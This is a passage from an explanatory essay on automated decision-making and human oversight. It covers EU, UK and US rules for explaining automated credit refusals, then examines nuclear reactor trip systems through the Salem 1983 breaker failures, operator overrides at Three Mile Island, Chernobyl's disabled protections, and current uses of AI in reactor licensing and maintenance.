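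The company then gave CK information showing that her credit was very good, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019, an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The company provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, ruled that the company had already done enough.

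CK went back to court, where a court-appointed expert proposed much fuller disclosure. It included the formula, the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard, and a company can't avoid the duty because its model is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different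 result.

The invented lender with a 7.7% limit, for example, would refuse the applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 40% and one late payment, whose predicted probability of default was 9.1%. A probability of 7.7% corresponds to z = −2.485. Solving the model's formula for the ratio, with one late payment, gives a maximum of

(−2.485 + 4.5 − 0.6) / 0.04 ≈ 35.4%.

The lender could therefore say that it would have approved the loan if the ratio had been 35%, or if there had been no late payment. That is more useful to most people than the formula. The applicant can check whether the late payment happened, and knows roughly how much debt to pay off before applying again. But the applicant can't tell from this explanation whether the model overestimates the risk of lending to people like them. A real model with thousands of features would also allow many such explanations, and the lender would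 choose which to give.

The ruling also limits the trade-secrecy defence that both SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had used. A company that considers the information secret must now give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Under the ruling, Austria cannot keep a law that generally denies access when it would compromise a trade secret. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

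These rights can take a long time to enforce. The EU court ruled more than five years after the decision in CK's favour, in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. Regulators can also impose fines. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a finance company, according to its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company had not adequately explained why when they asked. It accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process.

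### Changes to the law in the EU and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and that automated credit decisions could become the default.

The EU's member governments, which negotiate through the Council, have been more cautious. Their first draft appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A compromise text from April 2026 also kept the prohibition, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), but would make the contract exception easier to use. At present, someone could argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract if a human underwriter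 could have made the same decision. Under the compromise, a lender would not have to show that full automation was the only way to decide. That would help online lenders a good deal, although they would still have to offer human intervention afterwards.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks could not begin because the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The proposal had attracted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a new text.

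Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. For decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the Act replaces the general prohibition with a duty to provide safeguards. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A lender whose human review is only token can therefore usually continue, as long as it provides these safeguards.

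### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

In the US, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them that they can request them. The Act doesn't require a person to make or review the decision, so a company such as Upstart can automate most of its loans without relying on anything like the exceptions in Article 22.

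Genicot explains that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus themselves to disclose a consumer's score for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered it. This duty applies regardless of how anyone later uses the score. Under such a rule, OQ could have obtained the main factors behind her 85.96% score without first establishing whether the lender drew strongly on it.

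Reasons help most when they are specific and true. In one test, a small language model often output "Other" as the reason for refusing a mortgage, which would leave an applicant with nothing to check. A specific reason, such as too much debt for the applicant's income, can expose a mistake in the file. But if the file is correct and the applicant has a good answer, such as a new job that starts next month, the Act doesn't require anyone at the lender to consider it.

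## Automatic reactor shutdown, and the time it failed at Salem in 1983

A disputed loan application can wait a week for someone to review it, but a nuclear reactor that loses its cooling water may have to shut down within a minute or two. Its protection system therefore acts without waiting for human approval. The operators are on the loop and can also shut the reactor down by hand.

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. If the feedwater stops, the steam generators boil dry and the reactor loses its main way of getting rid of heat. The protection system is therefore set to trip the reactor when the water in a steam generator falls below a set level.

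Every reactor has a list of such rules. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, gives the list for boiling water reactors, the other main type. It includes power that is too high or rising too fast, low water or high pressure in the reactor vessel, and closed valves on the way to the turbine. These systems are rule-based, and nothing in them learns from data. (Learned models are only now reaching reactor control rooms.)

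The last step in an automatic shutdown is mechanical. At plants like Salem, electric power holds the control rods above the core. The power passes through two circuit breakers in series, and if either one opens or the power supply fails, the rods drop into the core. Engineers call this design fail-safe because the faults they expect put the reactor into its safe state.

### Two votes out of four

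A single sensor could miss a real emergency or shut down a healthy plant. A common arrangement therefore uses four channels, each with its own sensor and circuits, and shuts down the reactor when at least two of them signal a shutdown.

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, independently of the others. The vote fails only if three or four channels miss:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or 4 in a million.

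Suppose each channel also has a 1% chance of giving a false signal at a given moment. A false shutdown needs at least two at once:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000.

Other voting rules reduce one of these errors at the expense of the other.

| Signals needed for a trip | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
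| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 4 in 100 |
| Any two of four | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| All four | 4 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two of four channels to agree makes both missed trips and false trips much less likely than with a single channel, because the extra channels add evidence. Moving a single channel's threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The fourth channel also lets technicians take one out of service for repair. If the system then needs two of the remaining three, the chance of a missed trip rises to about 3 in 10,000 until they put it back.

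The boiling water reactors that Lochbaum describes use a variant called "one out of two taken twice". It splits the four sensors into two pairs and requires a signal from at least one sensor in each pair. With the same 1% figures, it would miss about 2 emergencies in 10,000 and have a false-trip chance of about 4 in 10,000.

### When the channels fail together

All these figures depend on the word "independently". The same technician may have calibrated all four sensors wrongly, or all four may contain the same badly designed part. Suppose that 5% of channel failures have a shared cause that disables every channel at once. The chance of that is

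0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

The system is now about 125 times as likely to fail as the first calculation suggested, and independent failures contribute only about 3 in a million to that probability. A fifth channel would cut the independent part to almost nothing but leave the 5 in 10,000 from common-cause failures unchanged. A second way of shutting down that works differently would help against common-cause failures.

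### Thirty minutes without an operator

An operator can also shut down the reactor with a switch, but designers are reluctant to count on this. When they check a design, they assume that a pump fails or a pipe breaks and calculate what follows. They generally "take no credit" for operators in the first part of the accident, which means that the plant has to stay safe during that time without their help.

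The design requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) call for enough automation that operators don't have to act within a period the designer can justify. People often call this the 30-minute rule, although the period varies. Several European countries use 30 minutes, while US practice sets different times for different kinds of event. The reason is much the same everywhere. At the start of an accident, operators may face dozens of alarms and must work out what has happened before choosing what to do.

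The rule limits what designers may rely on, but operators may still act sooner. Every control room has a manual trip because the engineers' list of dangerous conditions may be incomplete, and because an operator can sometimes notice a problem developing before any reading reaches its limit. Unnecessary trips do little harm. Letting operators override safety systems is far riskier, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl showed.

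### Two failures in three days

Salem Unit 1 is a pressurised water reactor in New Jersey, designed by Westinghouse. In February 1983 its owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, was bringing it back to full power after refuelling.

On the evening of 22 February, with the reactor at 20% power, operators were switching equipment from one electrical supply to another when part of the system failed. They lost a coolant pump, the normal lighting and control of the only feedwater pump in use. Alarms went off across the control room and the water level in the steam generators fell quickly. A supervisor ordered a manual trip at about the moment the level reached its limit and the protection system sent its own trip signal.

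Both breakers stayed closed after the automatic signal. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the manual switch, put it back and turned it, and the breakers opened. In a reply to questions from then-Senator Joseph Biden, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1983) put the delay at 3.6 seconds.

Nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. The plant's computer printed a timed list of events, with the automatic signal ahead of the manual one. Staff who reviewed the list checked the order of events but not the intervals between them, and concluded that the automatic signal had shut down the reactor. A working breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so the 3.6-second delay should have revealed the fault. But procedures didn't require anyone to examine the timing, and the reviewers were concentrating on the electrical failure. Managers approved a restart the next day.

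The supervisor's good judgement had hidden the fault. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing problem from operators by compensating for it. At Salem, the operators instead compensated for the failed automatic trip, and the plant ran for most of the next three days without a working one.

At 12:21 a.m. on 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low again. The protection system sent its signal, but both breakers stayed closed. About 25 seconds later the operators tripped the reactor by hand. Technicians found the faulty parts within about two hours. On 26 February, questions from NRC inspectors led the company to go back to the printout from the 22nd, where it discovered that the same thing had happened.

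### What the crew knew

The operators on 25 February didn't realise they were making up for a failed protection system. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), they "neither understood nor trusted" what the panels showed. The operators the NRC interviewed could not say whether a red light meant that the system had demanded a trip or that the breakers had opened. Some generally doubted alarms until another instrument confirmed them. So the crew assessed the plant's state themselves, decided it needed to shut down, and recognised the failure only about half an hour later.

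Their distrust had some basis. Tests after the event showed that a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could light the alarm panel but be too short to trip the reactor, so an alarm could appear when no shutdown was due.

This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, and it's hard to say whether more trust would have helped. A crew that trusted the panel would have turned the switch at once if they understood it, but if they misread the red light, they might have believed that the rods were already in. The operators at Salem took longer than they needed to, but they did use evidence from other instruments. The NRC judged their response time reasonable, given their poor training and procedures.

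### Why the switch worked when the signal did not

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. In the first, the undervoltage trip, a coil holds a latch in place while it has power. A trip signal cuts the power, the latch releases, and a lever lifts a bar that opens the breaker. The second device, the shunt trip, opens the breaker when current flows through its coil.

On the day of the second failure, the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explained to other plants that automatic signals went only to the undervoltage trip, while the manual switch operated both the undervoltage trip and the shunt trip. The undervoltage trips had stuck in both breakers, but the manual switch worked because the shunt trips had not.

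The undervoltage trip, which stuck at Salem, was the fail-safe device. A shunt trip doesn't work in a power cut, so it makes sense that the designers relied on the undervoltage trip for automatic shutdown. NRC regulations didn't require the shunt trip to meet safety standards, and the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it. But the fail-safe design guarded only against a loss of power, and the undervoltage trip failed because of friction.

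Consultants for the NRC found rough, worn latches, and one of Salem's breakers needed 38 ounces of force to lift the bar, above Westinghouse's limit of 31. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers from their installation in 1976 until January 1983, although the company had manuals that recommended it. After a similar failure at the Robinson plant in 1973, Westinghouse had advised customers to clean and lightly lubricate the undervoltage trips, at first every six months. Salem's managers said they had never known of this advice. The crew that serviced the breakers in January, which included a Westinghouse representative, hadn't seen it either.

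Lochbaum later wrote that bad maintenance had "glued" the trip relays in place, but Dircks listed several possible contributors, including dirt, wear, missing lubrication and corrosion from the wrong lubricant. The most probable source of the wear was frequent use. Some of that use came from routine testing, so the tests may have helped wear out the parts they were meant to check.

Whatever the exact mix of causes, both breakers had the same design, age and history of neglect. A later risk analysis, the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, estimates how much such shared traits raise the chance of both failing. Its standard model gives one breaker a 0.15% chance of failing to open. If the two were independent, both would fail about twice in a million demands. But the model includes an assumed 19% chance that the second breaker will fail once the first has, which raises the chance of both failing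 to 2.8 in 10,000, more than 100 times as high.

A single breaker had already stuck at Salem's other reactor in August 1982 and again in January 1983, and the NRC knew of similar cases at four other plants. Each time the second breaker worked, so the reactor was still protected, which probably made these warnings look less serious than they were.

A manual switch can't help if the fault is in the equipment it activates. On 28 June 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama pressed the buttons to shut down Unit 3, a boiling water reactor where water pressure drives the rods in. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes the event. Of the 185 rods, 76 did not go in fully. Water pushed out by the moving rods had to drain into a receiving volume, and a blockage had left that volume partly full on one side of the reactor. The operators had the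 authority and information they needed, and the button worked, but it took them four attempts over nearly 15 minutes to get all the rods in.

### If Salem had been at full power

The NRC judged that neither event at Salem seriously endangered the public, because the reactor was at low power and the operators acted quickly. Biden asked what would have happened if the reactor had been at full power.

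The NRC considered a complete loss of feedwater in a typical Westinghouse plant of this kind, with no automatic trip of the reactor or the turbine. If the operators trip the reactor within 30 seconds, as they did at Salem, it barely heats up. If they trip it within about 75 seconds, the pressure stays near its normal value of roughly 2,250 pounds per square inch (psi). If they take up to about 90 seconds, the pressure stays below 3,200 psi, above which valves needed for emergency cooling may bend permanently. A later trip does little to lower the peak pressure, which the NRC estimated at 3,650 psi for the typical plant and Westinghouse calculated at 3,200 psi for Salem.

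So a crew as fast as the one on 25 February would have had about a minute to spare. That is ample time to turn a switch but little time to work out which alarms to believe, and it is negligible by the standards of the 30-minute rule.

The later risk analysis assumed a 10% chance that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand. On that basis, it put the chance of core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 for each of the two events. This estimate is probably too high, because the analysts used a general model and did not adjust it for the reactor's low power.

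Biden also asked how such an improbable failure could happen twice in three days. A major government study had estimated that a reactor of this type would fail to trip about once in 28,000 demands. The two failures weren't independent, because the company had restarted the reactor with the same faulty parts. The NRC's staff said that taking Salem into account would roughly double their own estimate of the failure rate, which was close to the study's. They also conceded that the risk could vary between plants more than such studies implied, partly because of maintenance.

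### Faster operators and a second automatic system

The NRC proposed an $850,000 penalty and let the plant restart once the company made a set of changes. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wrote that he did not share his colleagues' confidence that they had found and fixed the underlying causes.

One of the changes was to when operators should trip the reactor by hand. Under Salem's old procedure, they were to do so if they saw that the automatic trip had not worked. Under the new one, they were to do so whenever the panels showed a demand for an automatic trip, without first assessing the plant. This gives up some human judgement for speed, which seems worthwhile where an unnecessary trip does little harm. NRC staff walked through the steps in the control room and found that an operator could complete all of them there in under half a minute.

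The company trained 56 licensed staff and gave them a written test that asked them to list the seven steps from memory. When the NRC looked at five of the papers, only one listed the steps without a mistake. At least one operator also questioned the instruction to shut off the turbine before confirming that the reactor had tripped, because the turbine carries heat away. But shutting off the turbine saves the water left in the steam generators. According to the calculations, doing so within 30 seconds would cut the peak pressure in the typical plant from 3,650 to about 2,700 psi, even if the rods never went in.

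The NRC's *Issue 75* summarises the requirements that the agency sent to every US reactor owner in July 1983. Owners had to analyse each unplanned shutdown before restarting, and test safety equipment after maintenance. Owners of Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip, so that it would trigger both devices, as the manual switch already did.

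Both devices still acted on the same breakers. Regulators had worried since the late 1960s about an "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS), in which a fairly ordinary fault occurs, such as a pump failure, and the rods don't go in. Manufacturers had long argued that protection against such an unlikely event would cost too much. A new proposal was about 95% complete when Salem failed, and NRC staff (1983) wrote that July that the incidents had led to "a concerted effort to expedite" it. The final rule came out in June 1984.

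The rule required pressurised water reactors to have equipment, separate from the trip system and different in design, that automatically shuts off the turbine and starts a backup supply of feedwater. In the full-power case, this means no operator has to act in the first two minutes. Reactors from Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering also needed a second, different system for releasing the rods, but Westinghouse plants such as Salem did not. For boiling water reactors, the rule required another way of inserting the rods, an automatic stop for the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a stronger system for injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons and so stops the chain reaction without the rods.

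Backup systems have become more important as plants replace older circuits with computers. Four channels that run the same program may all produce the same error, which a vote among them would not catch. The IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* describes the usual remedy, a second system of a different design that can take over some or all of the first one's functions. Canada's CANDU reactors go further and have two complete shutdown systems, one that drops rods and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Countries still disagree about how different the backup has to be and whether it may also run on a computer.

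## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: operators who overrode automatic protection

At Salem, operators made up for an automatic system that had failed. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, four years earlier, the automatic systems mostly worked, and operators turned one of them off. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, operators blocked several protections around a test in April 1986, and the reactor exploded seconds after an operator pressed the shutdown button. Both plants had protection systems that followed fixed rules, and the operators on the loop had the authority to override them. Three Mile Island is fairly good evidence that operators should not have that authority. Chernobyl is a poor example, although people often cite the two accidents together as proof.

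### Two hours with an open valve

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 it lost its feedwater, and the turbine shut down. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and within six seconds a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut down automatically 9 to 12 seconds after the accident began. These times come from a preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident.

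The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open and the circuit began to lose water. After about two minutes the pressure had fallen to 1,600 psi, and emergency pumps started automatically to force more water in. Operators stopped one of these pumps at about four and a half minutes and another at about ten and a half. They restarted the injection about a minute later but ran it only intermittently.

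By six minutes into the accident, water in the circuit was turning to steam. The main coolant pumps kept a mixture of water and steam moving past the fuel, but the pumps were vibrating, so the operators shut them off too, between 75 and 100 minutes into the accident. The core soon began to heat up. After about 2.3 hours, operators closed a second valve, which isolated the leak. About half the core melted, but most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant.

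The operators cut the injection because they thought the circuit had too much water. No instrument measured the water around the fuel directly, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the circuit that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. When the pressuriser has plenty of water, the rest of the circuit is usually full. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so water surged up into the tank while steam formed elsewhere in the circuit. The level began to rise rapidly after one minute and was soon off the top of the scale.

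The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely with water. Without its steam cushion, a small change in temperature can cause a large jump in pressure and damage the circuit. So when the water level rose very high with the emergency pumps running, they saw what looked like a clear reason to stop the pumps. The relief valve also appeared to have closed, because its light on the control panel had gone out. But the light showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped, not whether the valve had closed.

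Some of the evidence suggested that the circuit was not overfull. The pressure was low, which would be hard to explain if it were, and the pipe leading from the relief valve was hot. The crew discounted the hot pipe because they knew the valve had been leaking for some time. The automatic system had started the pumps because the pressure was low, and its simple rule was right this time.

President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by John Kemeny, which concluded in October 1979 that inappropriate operator action was the main factor that had turned an incident into a serious accident. It found that the incident would have stayed minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps running. It attributed the crew's actions to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. More than 100 alarms had gone off early in the accident,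 and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The simulator they had trained on could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell.

Nearly the same sequence had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, and operators cut the injection because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to warn its customers against stopping the pumps too early, but no warning reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

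The crew at Three Mile Island had full authority to act and more than an hour and a half to do so before the core began to overheat. More time probably would not have helped them much, because they were waiting for the reading on the wrong instrument to return to normal.

### Three versions of a rule in three weeks

The NRC issued its first instruction on overriding safety systems four days after the accident began. *Bulletin 79-05* (1979) told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety features "without sufficient cause". The crew at Three Mile Island thought they had sufficient cause, so this instruction would hardly have stopped them.

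On 5 April the NRC removed that exception and set measurable conditions for stopping the emergency pumps. If low pressure had started the pumps automatically, operators had to leave them running until either a separate set of low-pressure pumps had taken over and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes, or the emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. If the water later came within 50°F of boiling, operators had to turn the emergency pumps back on. The NRC also told plants to instruct operators not to rely on the pressuriser level alone.

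Under these conditions, the crew at Three Mile Island would not have been allowed to stop the pumps. During the accident, they turned off the first one after about two and a half minutes of injection. A minute and a half later, the water was at 584°F and had begun to boil, so there was no margin left below the boiling point.

But an absolute ban is also dangerous, because pumping cold water into a hot reactor vessel at high pressure can crack it. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), issued on 21 April, allowed operators to override a safety system if leaving it on would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel. The NRC sent the same rule to plants with Westinghouse reactors and boiling water reactors. The final version still leaves a decision to operators, but ties it to temperature and pressure, which they can check. The earlier wording, "sufficient cause", had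 left them to judge by whatever evidence seemed most convincing.

Operators at Three Mile Island had no display of the margin to boiling. They could work it out from the pressure, the temperature and a printed table of steam properties, but that is a lot to ask during an accident. In a letter attached to the NRC's bulletin of 21 April, the agency's advisory committee recommended showing operators this information at all times. The NRC later required such a display, along with a separate screen for the most important safety readings. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as a shrinking margin to boiling, without first working out which part had failed. From 1987, NRC rules generally required plants to test operators on a simulator modelled on their own control room.

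Some of the changes increased the reliance on automatic protection. At Three Mile Island the relief valve opened at 2,255 psi, but the reactor did not trip until the pressure reached 2,355 psi. The NRC asked plants to consider changing these settings so that the reactor would trip first and the valve would usually stay shut. It also asked for a new automatic trip as soon as feedwater or the turbine was lost, before the pressure had risen. But since 1983 NRC regulations have also let a senior operator approve a departure from the plant's licence in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the licence is apparent.

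### What the operators at Chernobyl had switched off

The test at Chernobyl Unit 4 concerned a safety measure. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, which would keep spinning for a while if the plant lost outside power, could run the cooling pumps during that time. The most useful account of the accident is INSAG-7, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote it to correct its 1986 report, INSAG-1, and attached a 1991 report by a Soviet commission.

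Operators began reducing power early on 25 April, but the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor ran at half power for much of the day. At 00:28 on 26 April, while they were switching between control systems, power dropped unexpectedly from 500 megawatts (MW) to about 30 MW. They could raise it only to 200 MW, about 6% of full power. The test plan called for 700 MW, but they went ahead.

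At such low power, xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the chain reaction, was building up in the core. To compensate, the operators withdrew nearly all the 211 control rods. Some of the automatic controls that used detectors inside the core did not work at this power. The IAEA's advisers wrote that an operator in this position had to rely mainly on experience and intuition, and might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

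INSAG-1 had listed three protections that the crew disabled. The later findings on these and other protections are much less damning.

| Protection | What the operators did | Was it allowed? | Effect on the accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency core cooling | Disconnected it at 14:00 on 25 April | The chief engineer had approved it, but the Soviet commission found that it broke another procedure | None |
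| Reactor trip if both turbines stop | Blocked it at about 00:43 on 26 April | Yes, at low power | Probably none, since a trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Reactor trip on low water in the steam drums | Left it at a less sensitive setting | No | None |
| Turbine trip on low steam pressure | Lowered the limit slightly | Yes | None |
| Reactor trips on high or fast-rising power | Left them on | Not applicable | They acted only after the power surge had begun |

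The advisers still thought the crew had treated these systems too lightly. Emergency cooling was off for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, which the test did not require.

The most important violation was of a limit that no automatic system enforced. Operators had to keep a minimum "reactivity margin", measured as the equivalent number of control rods still in the core. If it fell to 15, they were supposed to shut the reactor down immediately. A calculation after the accident put the margin at 8 just before the test.

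The crew probably did not know the figure at the time. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result, and the plant's computer became unreliable during the test. But the crew did know about the limit. They had run the reactor below it for several hours the previous day, and the Soviet commission assumed that this was deliberate. The crew thought the limit was meant to keep power evenly distributed through the core, and nobody had told them that it also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work.

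### Why the shutdown button added power

The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew cut off steam to the turbine and four of the eight main coolant pumps began to slow. For the next 36 seconds, nothing in the recorded readings required anyone to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the Soviet commission could not establish.

Most of the control rods had graphite attached below their neutron-absorbing section. When operators withdrew a rod, the graphite kept water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite, out of the space the absorber had left. With the rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod moved back down, the graphite pushed out the water below, and the chain reaction in the lower part of the core sped up.

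If enough rods had been partly inserted, their absorbing sections would have started to slow the reaction at once. But nearly all of them started from the top. The upper and lower halves of the core were also behaving almost like separate reactors, so the absorbers entering the upper half did little to restrain the lower one. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. Assuming that they covered the 7 metres at a steady speed, the graphite took about

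1.25 ÷ (7 ÷ 18) ≈ 3.2 seconds

to push out the water at the bottom. The alarms for excessive power came on three seconds after the operator pressed the button.

Steam then made the surge much worse. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, graphite sustains the chain reaction and the cooling water mainly absorbs neutrons. When the water boils, it absorbs fewer of them, so power rises and more water boils. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's cover and jammed the rods about halfway down.

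The exact sequence is less certain than this account may suggest. In one set of calculations that the IAEA published, a 20% difference in the assumed starting conditions raised the calculated power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its initial level. The institute that designed the reactor concluded that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and suggested additional causes such as a problem with the pumps. The Soviet commission rejected this because nobody had produced quantitative proof of such a cause in four years. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but said it did not matter which flaw had come last, because several could have caused a similar accident.

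A trip is supposed to put the reactor into a safe state, but at Chernobyl it led to the explosion. The Soviet commission thought that from about 00:30 any emergency shutdown, automatic or manual, would have damaged the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. The blocked turbine trip would have inserted the same rods, so it would not have saved the reactor.

### Were the operators reckless or misinformed?

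The Soviet delegation put almost all the blame on the crew when it presented its account in Vienna in August 1986. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, spokesmen for Western nuclear power endorsed this emphasis on human error while reassuring the public that their own reactors were different. A fact file from the European Nuclear Society still attributes the accident to a crew that "switched off safety systems so they could carry out a test".

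By 1992 the IAEA's advisers had moved much of the blame to the design. Engineers had discovered the rod problem in late 1983, during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The chief designer told other plants that he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but this limit never came into force. The crew at Chernobyl didn't know about the problem, and no one had told them the real causes of a similar accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975. Psychologists who compared the crew with staff at other Soviet plants found nothing unusual that could explain the accident.

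INSAG-7 called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged" and most strongly criticised the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was plainly not in the planned condition. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for his role, thought even this version was wrong. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) rejected the advisers' view that the high flow of coolant had made the reactor unstable by causing boiling at the bottom of the core. He and the reactor's designers had equally strong interests in blaming each other.

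Three Mile Island is a good case for preventing operators from overriding safety systems. A lock that kept the emergency pumps running would have protected the core, as long as it had an exception for danger to the reactor vessel. At Chernobyl, locks on the protections that the crew had blocked would have made no difference. An automatic limit on withdrawing control rods would have helped, because the crew could not have forced the power back up and would have had to abandon the test. But only designers who took the danger seriously would have installed such a limit, and the RBMK's designers had known about the danger for more than two years without installing one.

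Telling the operators about the rods would have cost far less. It would probably have helped, because they would have known that they could not rely on the shutdown button to save them. But a crew that had already run the reactor for hours below a known limit might have taken the risk anyway.

The Soviet commission thought the problem was more fundamental than a missing warning. Designers had left several protective functions to operators because automating them would have caused too many shutdowns. For example, operators had to switch the setting of the water-level trip in the steam drums by hand as conditions changed. The RBMK's designers trusted operators to follow instructions perfectly but didn't explain what the instructions were for, whereas the designers Bainbridge described distrusted operators. Representatives of the institute responsible for the reactor's science later conceded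 that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions".

After the Chernobyl accident, the plants made it harder to bypass the emergency protection. New operating limits prohibited a bypass while the reactor was at power, and any bypass required two keys. Soviet officials told the IAEA that plants also replaced the control rods with a version that left no water column at the bottom, and cut the insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds. They added 24 fast rods that could act in under 2.5 seconds, and changed the fuel and absorbers so that boiling would add less power. Plants were no longer allowed to operate steadily below 700 MW.

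The minimum margin for continued operation rose from 15 rods to 30, and the control room got a numerical display of the margin. The commission noted that the main technical measures were ready less than a month and a half after the explosion, and took this as evidence that the designers had understood the reactor's weaknesses before the accident.

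## Artificial intelligence in reactor control rooms

The automatic systems at Salem, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl followed rules that engineers had written. Nuclear companies and laboratories now also use learned models, for jobs whose risks differ greatly. Claims about AI running nuclear plants often fail to distinguish between these jobs.

| Use | Examples | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
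| Paperwork and licensing | Searching the regulator's documents, drafting licence applications | Search deployed, drafting demonstrated |
| Maintenance and diagnosis | Predicting which equipment needs attention, monitoring core temperatures | Deployed at a few reactors |
| Control of normal operation | Small power adjustments | Demonstrated on a research reactor |
| Protection system | Deciding when to trip the reactor | Apparently neither deployed nor demonstrated |

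### Paperwork and maintenance

Licence applications contain long safety reports that engineers compile from many sources. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, said it would draft such reports with a Microsoft tool, according to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. The American Nuclear Society reported in April 2026 that the department had completed a trial in which a tool from the company Everstar generated one chapter of an application. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About AI* describes an AI-based search of the agency's document library, which opened to the public in January 2025.

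In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), nuclear safety specialist Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argue that faster drafting misses the point of licensing, which is for engineers to work out and explain why a plant is safe. They think language models cannot help with this at all. That seems too strong, since much of the work is compiling existing data. But a fluent draft does make it easier for a company to submit a safety argument that none of its engineers has worked through.

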